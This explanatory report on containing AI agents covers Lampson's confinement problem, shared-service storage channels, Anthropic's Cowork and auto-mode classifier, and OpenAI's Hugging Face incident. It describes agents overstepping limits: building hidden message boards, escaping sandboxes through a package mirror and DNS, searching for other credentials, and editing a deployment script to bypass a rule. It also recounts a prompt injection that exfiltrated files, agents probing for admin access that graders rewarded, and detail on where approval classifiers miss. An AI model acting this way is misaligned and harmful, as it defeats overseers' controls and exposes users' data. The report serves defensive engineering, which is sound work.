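A team can cut off an agent's network access to keep it from reaching production. But the agent usually still has to install software packages and call a language model, so a few services stay reachable. If other agents or outsiders use the same services, they and the agent can still affect each other.

### Lampson's confinement problem

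Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson calls this the confinement problem. A leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer because it usually leaves no evidence.

Total isolation, the strictest solution, forbids the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson rejects it as "quite impractical", since even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak information. The alternative is transitivity, which requires any program that the confined program calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. This rule applies to an agent's package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of public software libraries. If the mirror can reach the internet, it is not confined, and the agent's isolation depends on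 nobody being able to misuse the mirror.

Lampson sorts leaks into three kinds:

- In a storage channel, one party writes where another reads, either at once or later. A temporary file is enough.
- A legitimate channel carries information as part of the job. For example, a program could encode data in the bill for its own use.
- A covert channel was never intended to carry information. A program can slow the computer down in a pattern that another program detects.

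Storage channels matter most for agents because they can carry whole files. Write W(a) for everything that agent a can write to, and R(b) for everything that agent b can read. A storage channel runs from a to b if the two sets overlap:

W(a) ∩ R(b) ≠ ∅

A firewall that blocks direct connections between two agents does not remove the overlap if both can still reach the same mirror. When a thousand agents can read and write the same folder, there are 1,000 × 999 one-way channels between them, or nearly a million.

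Lampson thought storage channels were fairly straightforward to block, but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Even a program with read-only access can sometimes send a signal. If the system locks a file while a program has it open, the program can signal by opening and closing the file, because another program can detect the lock. Lampson's remedy is to give the confined program its own copy as soon as another program tries to write to the file.

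### An approved address and an attacker's account

An approved destination can also give an agent a channel to outsiders, as Anthropic learned with Cowork. A proxy limits Cowork's network traffic to a list of domains, which includes Anthropic's API because Cowork cannot work without it.

Someone outside the company reported a way to steal files despite the proxy. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the workspace to that account. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly" and the data still got out. The proxy checked that the destination was on the approved list, but not whose account would receive the files.

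Anthropic now suggests treating each entry on a list of approved domains as a "capability grant" that permits every function available there. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. By the same reasoning, approving a website that anyone can edit also approves its use as a public message board. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted on a German wiki over six weeks. The messages included test answers and possible ways out of the sandbox.

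Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. The check must happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The token has a narrower scope than the user's credential, and Anthropic can revoke it separately.

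This resembles Lampson's principle of masking, in which the customer, not the confined program, determines what goes into a channel. Anthropic's proxy fixes only the account, so the agent still chooses the contents but can no longer use this route to send them to another account.

Destination filters are still worth having. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt with instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the user, but a filter that blocked the address would have stopped the credentials from getting out.

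### One package service for many runs

In OpenAI's research environment, the same service contained a storage channel and an indirect route to the internet. The company trains and tests models in containers, one per run. It intended most agents to work alone and gave many of them no internet access. It ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, so that agents could install software. According to OpenAI's technical report, this was partly a security measure, because the containers would not need to contact public package sites directly.

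Many runs used the same credential, which let them upload files as well as download packages. The service had internet access so that it could fetch the packages. Between May and July 2026, agents used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and some went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They did not examine OpenAI's remedies, so the account of those remedies comes from the company itself.

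The agents exchanged their first messages without needing any software flaws, though they did need them to reach the internet. According to OpenAI, the agents set up the original message board with the credential the company had given them. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it "just bad design" to isolate agents and then give them all access to one networked component. That criticism is fair for the messages, since fully patching the service would not have stopped them. JFrog advises its customers to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can access.

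These were unusual conditions. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, so the numbers reveal little about ordinary coding agents. But the first request for help, on 12 May, came from a training task that depended on a protein database. The agent could not get the file it needed and left a note asking others to upload it. (The next section covers why the models strayed.)

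#### A repair that left the channel open

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists earlier chances to intervene. One team saw an agent using the message board in late May. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to the board again, but on-call staff decided the test could continue.

The service failed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. Over the next two days, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted the types of request agents could make. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board that used folder names instead of file contents and did not depend on the shared credential.

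OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board. They therefore repaired a break-in without looking for other places where one agent could write and another could read. Folder names are the kind of storage that Lampson expected people to miss.

The package service also passed information from earlier runs to later ones. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found secrets that previous agents had left in a readable part of the cache and used them to regain administrator access. In another case, agents replaced a trusted container image in the cache with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used it, but the online shop's package cache carries the same risk.

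### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked agents' access to the package service, and it later removed the service from this research environment altogether. Its broader plan includes these changes to the infrastructure:

- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that high-risk runs can still reach.
- High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another system, such as a shared service or a private network link. Where the work requires web content, they may use only a controlled caching service.
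- Two independent layers of network controls apply to high-risk runs, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster of machines that hosts it.
- New controls are meant to prevent a run or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), compromising one run or one supporting service should no longer be enough to reach the internet. That holds only if the two layers don't share an exception. In July, OpenAI's outbound controls correctly refused a direct connection from one agent, which then reached the internet through the package service. A second layer that also exempted the package service would not have stopped it.

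OpenAI reports that the work brought "great cost and delays", including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. A significant number of runs on its most capable model were still paused in mid-August. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

These measures did not end the problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in DNS filtering. DNS, the lookup service that turns website names into network addresses, is easy to overlook as a shared service because almost every networked program uses it.

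In October, OpenAI announced that it would end internet access for its most advanced models during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline replacement, which the company tested by having its strongest models attack it. The problems those models found included communication across isolated tasks.

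### Rules for shared services

Rapid7, a security company, argues that package mirrors and build systems become part of the security boundary when they sit between an agent and the internet. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, blames the escalation at OpenAI on a single shared component that had more access than it needed. A team can reduce that access in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

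Each run should have its own credential, which expires when the run ends. The service can then log what each run did and block one without stopping the others. OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and at that scale a program has to issue and revoke the credentials. That program is another shared service to protect. Separate credentials also achieve little if they all give access to the same folder.

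Access should be read-only by default, since an agent that only installs packages doesn't need to upload any. But many mirrors fetch a package when someone first requests it and then keep a copy, so one agent's download can change what another agent sees. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents noticed one another through such traces in the cache. A stricter mirror holds only packages that a separate process has loaded in advance. It needs no internet connection of its own, which closes the indirect route. However, an agent has to wait for any package nobody anticipated, and security fixes arrive late unless someone keeps the mirror current.

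Where agents need to write, each run should have its own storage, which the service erases afterwards. This is awkward for a cache, which exists to share work. One compromise is to give every run the same read-only base and its own writable layer, though some runs will then repeat the same downloads and builds. Erasing a layer can also destroy evidence of what went wrong, so the team needs to keep logs where agents cannot reach them.

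A network rule should specify the operation and the account as well as the destination. For example, it could permit downloads from one mirror with one run's credential. A proxy that enforces this must read the traffic and interpret each service's requests, and someone has to maintain it as those services change. Anthropic's own proxy failed, while the established isolation software held. Turning off an unnecessary function in the service is safer than relying on a proxy to block it.

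Applied to four common services, the rules look like this:

| Service | Possible channel | Limit | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package mirror | Uploaded files, or requests the mirror makes for an agent | Downloads only, from packages loaded in advance | Waiting for new packages |
| Build cache | An entry that one run writes and another reads | Read-only base with a private layer per run | Repeated work and extra storage |
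| Message queue | A message to another run's job | Separate queues, with a fixed list of permitted messages | More setup when agents need to cooperate |
| Build machine | Leftover files, or the machine's own credentials and network access | A fresh machine for each build, with only the access that build needs | Slower builds |

Stronger isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Anthropic found that Cowork's virtual machine kept out the security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

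None of these limits removes covert channels such as patterns in a machine's workload. Lampson warned that blocking them could take a lot of resources and suggested limiting their capacity instead, which would take fewer. Even a channel that carries one bit per second can leak a 128-bit key in about two minutes. Most teams would do better to keep passwords and keys out of the agent's environment than to try to disguise how busy a machine is.

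The online shop could start by letting the staging agent read the common package cache but write only to a private layer. The agent could then replace the faulty library and repair the login without changing the next production build. A developer would have to copy the new library into the common cache, and could test it with the production site first.

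## Boundaries stated in instructions or taught in training

The online shop can also tell its agent what to leave alone. A developer might write in the project file: "Clear the expired staging sessions. This volume also serves the live site, so don't touch anything that belongs to customers, and ask if you can't tell." No command list or path rule could express all of that. The stated purpose lets the agent rule out deletions unrelated to expired sessions. The disk may not record which files belong to customers in any form that a rule could test. A rule that matches command patterns can make the agent ask before running a particular command, but it can't detect when the agent is unsure.

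However, the instruction only influences the model and can't block an action. If the agent requests the wrong deletion anyway, the cloud provider checks the credential and doesn't read the project file. The PocketOS agent also had written rules, and it broke them when it deleted the production volume.

Developers can also teach a boundary in training. In reinforcement learning, they give a model many tasks, score its attempts and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model then tends to respect the boundary in later tasks even when its instructions don't state it, but training doesn't guarantee that it will.

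### Patterns in Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic has published examples adapted from its internal log of agents' misbehaviour. Three patterns matter most for shared systems:

- **A vague request read broadly.** A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.
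- **A search for other credentials.** An agent's login failed partway through a task. Without asking, it searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens, which might have belonged to a different job.
- **A target guessed from its name.** A user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It could have been someone else's.

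The PocketOS agent followed the second pattern when it searched for a Railway token. In each case the agent was pursuing the user's goal and filled a gap in the request with its own guess. Anthropic has the model that reviews such actions treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, a user who asks "can we fix this?" has not authorised a repair. An operator could include the same rule in the agent's written instructions. The examples illustrate how agents overstep, but they don't establish how often it happens.

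### OverAct: counting calls nobody requested

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, measured one mild form of overstepping, in which an agent looks up more private data than the request needs. Their benchmark covers eight areas: banking, healthcare, online shopping, email and calendars, personnel records, smart homes, travel and social media. Each area has six tools for looking things up. Two annotators decided which tools each request strictly required, and the benchmark compares those with the tools the agent calls:

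scope inflation = number of tools called ÷ number of tools needed

The 720 requests are written at three levels of precision. A score of 2 means that the agent called twice as many tools as it needed. For example, when asked "What is my checking account balance?", one model planned to fetch the savings balance and recent transactions as well.

All seven models overstepped, with average scores ranging from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Three Qwen models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code fell in between. DeepSeek-v3 looks restrained partly because it skipped a fifth of the calls it needed. The wording of the request mattered most. Precise requests produced almost no extra calls, while vague ones pushed the score to about 2.7. The score rose with the number of tools up to about 24, then levelled off. Changing the randomness of the models' output made no significant difference.

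Zhang and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Suppose the agent gives a tool a probability θ of being needed. Omitting a needed tool costs c⁻, and calling an unneeded one costs c⁺. Calling the tool is the better bet when θc⁻ is greater than (1 − θ)c⁺, which rearranges to:

θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)

If an omission is four times as bad as an unnecessary call, the threshold is 1/5, and the agent calls any tool with more than a 20% chance of being useful. When a request is vague, more tools pass that threshold. Zhang and colleagues present this as an interpretation and do not claim that models calculate this way. Still, the formula shows why a habit that is tolerable for lookups would be dangerous for deletions. If a wrong deletion is 99 times as bad as a missed one, the agent should be 99% sure before it deletes anything.

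#### The effect of five instructions

Zhang and colleagues then added one of five instructions to the prompt. These are the averages across the seven models:

| Instruction added | Scope inflation | Needed calls made | Categories of personal data exposed by extra calls, per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.72 | 93% | 1.34 |
| Permission list: use only these tools | 0.96 | 95% | 0.01 |
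| Explicit scope: do only what the user explicitly requested | 1.42 | 89% | 0.90 |
| Data minimisation: access only the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% | 0.53 |
| Restating intent: first say what the user is asking for | 1.74 | 96% | 1.33 |
| Clarification: if the request is ambiguous, ask before acting | 1.09 | 74% | 0.59 |

The permission list worked almost perfectly, but it named exactly the tools that the annotators had marked as necessary. When Zhang and colleagues added spare tools to the list, the models made extra calls roughly in proportion. An operator who knows the exact list in advance could have the harness enforce it, which would be safer than putting it in the prompt.

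Asking for clarification has the lowest score of the other four, but mainly because the models made fewer calls of every kind. It exposed slightly more unneeded data than the instruction to minimise did. The benchmark is also unfair to it, since nobody answers the agent's question and the request then counts as a failure. Restating the request did not lower the average score, which rose slightly, mostly because DeepSeek-v3 started making many more calls.

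A sixth approach, SelfAudit, tells the agent to list its planned calls, justify each from the user's words and remove those it cannot justify. On the less precise requests, it cut scope inflation from 2.28 to 1.68 in four models. Asking for justification without removal raised the score to 2.42. For a team writing instructions, this suggests telling the agent to drop unnecessary steps, because an agent that only has to justify its steps can usually find a reason.

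#### Limits of the test

OverAct's tools only read data, so the results do not show how often an agent would delete or change something without permission. The results also depend on a very literal reading of each request. For "Give me an update on my finances", the benchmark allows only the balance of the checking account, and many users would expect more. When annotators judged 340 of the extra calls as a user would, they considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% welcome. All seven models come from Chinese developers, so the figures may not apply to Claude or GPT models.

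### Destructive and out-of-scope actions in system cards

AI companies test for more serious overstepping before they release a model, and publish the results in a report called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written policy telling the agent when to stop and get the user's approval:

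| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumventing a restriction | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

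The written policy more than halved Sol's failures but made little difference to Astra, which had few without it. Training seems to have already given Astra most of the benefit that Sol, the older model, got from the policy.

Two other tests measured how the models behaved after a refusal. In one, a second model had blocked the agent's command and told it not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the agent met an ordinary barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way in during 64% of runs, and Astra during 19%. The two tests used different tasks, so the wording of the refusal may not explain the whole gap, but the results fit Joshi's advice that a refusal should explicitly forbid workarounds.

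The UK's AI Security Institute measured the effect of a scope rule more directly. It gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Adding one clear sentence therefore cut violations by about 97%. Asking for permission was less reliable. Astra often asked before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, including when it had identified them as automated in its reasoning.

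Failures also occur in ordinary work, though rarely. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model and had a monitor flag actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags, about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, but Astra received more flags for credential searches. In one case, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a staging workspace. The normal route did not allow this, so Astra made the change through an administrative connection to the database. A rule in a file that the agent can edit is only slightly stronger than an instruction. In another case, a deployment script allowed releases only from the main branch, and Astra edited the script to add an exception.

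These results may make the newer model look better than it is. In the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

In June 2026, Anthropic similarly judged Claude Mythos 5 to be better aligned overall than most earlier Claude models, but reported that it still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions". A newer model may not improve on the previous one. In late September, Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI was withholding Astra's successor because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI released newer models in November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

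### A production prompt and its baseline

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark the agents had been working on. Research models normally get a short, generic system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's request). OpenAI replaced it with the system prompt and harness that customers use in Codex, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, such attacks fell to under 1% of the baseline rate in the best case.

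That is a very large effect for a change that did not alter the model. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result does not show how much the prompt's wording contributed. "Under 1% of baseline" is a relative figure. If half of all runs overstepped at baseline, up to one in 200 might still do so, and the July tests involved tens of thousands of agents.

### Training that rewarded overstepping

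The models involved in the break-in had partly learned this behaviour in training. OpenAI describes a task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a simulated social media site. The site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time. The grader checked the result and rewarded the agent.

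A reward of that kind makes the model more likely to repeat its whole approach, including the search for unintended access. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident and found that such probing became more frequent as training went on, though nobody had intended to teach it. Some tasks were broken or missing a tool, and at that scale OpenAI could not find and repair them all.

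Unsolved tasks had a similar effect during testing. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join in. Hard tasks tend to take longer, so these figures do not separate the effects of difficulty and time.

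The same method can teach restraint. Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. OpenAI then tested it on some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, with a second copy of the answer planted in nearby infrastructure that was off limits. At the highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, Sol made a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, but it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match this test, which makes the result more impressive. It also cautions that the test covered only two planted services.

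### Whether words can be the boundary

One position is that instructions and training should never count as a boundary, because they only change how likely an action is. The evidence supports this wherever a single failure would be unacceptable. A rate of one serious flag per 1,600 tasks is low for one developer, but a large company could run that many tasks in a day. Failures also cluster in the situations where a boundary matters most, such as when a login fails or a task turns out to be impossible.

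The opposing position is that no list of hard limits can cover everything, so an agent also needs judgement. Anthropic concedes that its own list of risky allow rules will "inevitably be incomplete", and Chen and Lin's study suggests the same of deny-lists. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, combines alignment with sandboxes and safeguards that block actions, so in practice the company does not rely on judgement alone.

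The first position is stronger for any harm that an operator can name in advance and cannot undo. At the shop, deleting customers' uploads is such a harm, so the agent's credential should not allow it, regardless of the instructions in the project file. The agent needs judgement for the remaining choices, such as deciding whether a staging session is abandoned or a colleague is still using it for testing. For these choices, a specific instruction can prevent most mistakes, and the shop can recover from the rest.

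The developer should also tell the agent that an unfinished repair is an acceptable result, and that it should stop and report if it lacks the access it needs. None of these tests tried that exact instruction, but many of the worst cases began when an agent could not finish its task by legitimate means and kept going.

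## Approval of each action by people or by a second model

The online shop's agent may misjudge a deletion even when its instructions are clear. An approval step gives the user or a second model a chance to stop the deletion.

A reviewer can consider circumstances that no rule anticipated. But this helps only if the reviewer pays attention and knows the relevant facts.

### Approval fatigue

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a figure of 97% by August. Most prompts concern safe commands that a careful reviewer would also accept, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users do object to some things, since they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, though people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

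Many users avoid approval prompts. By June, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own allow rules for shell commands. Many of these rules covered a whole language interpreter, which permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Prompts can also tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports it examines. In 80 of these, actions ran without anyone reviewing them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

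### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to compare human review with auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews actions. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

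Anthropic's published totals are enough to work out every combination of decisions:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change.

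The result probably understates how careful people are with their own systems, since these testers had nothing to lose. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline over a session. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly could have reached their fiftieth sooner, so the later figure may include more careless people. The commands were obviously dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch, and the published results omit how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. Still, these limitations don't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

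Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Sending more actions to a tired reviewer can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention falls with every request and finds that the safest policy is to send only some of the risky actions for approval. The result comes from a modeled reviewer rather than an experiment on people, but it agrees with what happened to Anthropic's testers.

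### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order in which it handles an action, and Anthropic's March post explains the two stages of the classifier:

1. The harness applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory go ahead without review, with a few exceptions such as protected configuration files.
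3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands. Its first stage gives a one-word answer and is set to block when in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage examines the same material and reasons before deciding.
5. If the second stage also objects, the harness refuses the action and tells the agent why.

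The two stages save time and money, because the slower check runs only on actions that the faster one has flagged.

#### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool outputs because planted instructions usually arrive through them. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

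This means that if a user never mentioned a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query or invented it. Anthropic makes an exception for commands that could discard unsaved code changes. Claude Code checks for such changes itself and passes the result to the classifier. An operator can also attach notes to a tool's results for the classifier to read.

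#### Trusted infrastructure

The operator can describe the surrounding systems to the classifier in ordinary prose, including which domains and storage are trusted and which machines are production. Without a description, the classifier trusts only the working directory and the repository's configured remote copies. According to Anthropic, a machine counts as a sensitive target by default if "prod" or "production" is a whole word in its name, so "prod-db" qualifies but "webprod01" does not. Claude Code ignores descriptions in the project's own settings files, because an untrusted project could otherwise supply its own exceptions.

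The default rules block production deployments, changes to shared infrastructure and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Most of these blocks are soft, so an operator can override them by writing an exception, and a user can override them by specifically describing the action in a message. An operator can also write hard blocks, which a user's request cannot override.

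#### After a refusal

The agent can continue after a refusal, with an instruction from the harness to find a safer method and not try to get around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. An unattended run may have no user to ask. In March, Anthropic wrote that the harness would end such a run when it reached the refusal limit, but according to its current documentation, the action does not run and the agent keeps working. The newer behaviour wastes less work, but it lets an agent heading in the wrong direction keep proposing actions until one is approved.

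### Error rates and a confidence interval

Before release, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

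The second stage removes most false alarms but also approves some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. For overeager actions, the miss rate more than doubles.

The 17% figure comes from a small sample, about nine misses in 52. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

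The classifier missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, or 17%, but with so few cases the interval for its true miss rate runs from 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, at 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 cases.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which probably makes the result better than it would be on new cases. The current classifier is a newer model, and its miss rate may differ.

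### Consent to a goal is not consent to every step

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared copy. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

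Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. It now tells users in its documentation that to lift a block, they must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite.

The problem is worse when the user doesn't state the limits of a request. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, but each had a fixed set of targets that the agent was allowed to change. The reviewing models approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The rates at which they blocked authorised and out-of-scope actions did not differ significantly.

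These rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the benchmark concentrates on ambiguous requests. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned. A reviewer can't enforce a limit that nobody has stated. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request saying whose resources the agent could change, in which environment and for which component. They then submitted the same actions again:

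| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The extra sentence reduced both kinds of error, whereas stronger reviewing models did not reliably help. It affected the agents even more, and none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the sentence included. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a hurried developer might write one that is incomplete or wrong.

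The study also shows that a classifier can give different verdicts on the same action. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three rounds and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

### Can a reviewer tell that the volume is shared?

Suppose the shop's agent proposes to delete every session file more than a week old from the staging server's volume. The live site keeps customers' sessions on the same volume, but the command gives just a path and an age, so a reviewer who sees only the command cannot know that.

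Auto mode might still block the deletion, because the files existed before the session. But a developer who doesn't know the volume is shared could ask for exactly this deletion, specifying the path and the age of the files. The classifier would then have specific consent from someone who misunderstood the consequences. The agent might have looked up the volume and found that production uses it, but the classifier receives neither the lookup nor its result. A person reading the prompt could investigate before approving, but seems unlikely to do so after 50 prompts.

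The shop can give the classifier the missing fact that the volume also serves the live site. If the developer's note about this is in the project's instruction file, both the agent and the classifier receive it. The operator could also list the volume among the sensitive systems.

Even then, the reviewer has to know which files belong to staging. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when commands identified jobs only by number. Nine reviewing models approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when they were given the rules but not the tool outputs. They approved 4% when they could also read the outputs, which showed who owned each job. The shop could keep staging sessions in their own folder, so that the path in the command shows what the agent is about to delete.

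If the volume is mounted inside the agent's working directory, edits made with the file tools skip the classifier. Anthropic's reason is that users can review such edits through version control, but the shop doesn't keep customers' uploads there.

### OpenAI's auto-review

Codex has a similar reviewer, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that the reviewer should be a separate agent because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval step as another obstacle. The reviewer's only job is to decide whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary.

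In an illustration of the reviewer's workload at OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer method after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection.

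Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer receives tool outputs. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. At the shop, it would therefore be more likely than the classifier to detect that production uses the volume. But it reviews only actions that need approval, so it would not review the deletion if the volume were mounted in a folder where the agent may already write.

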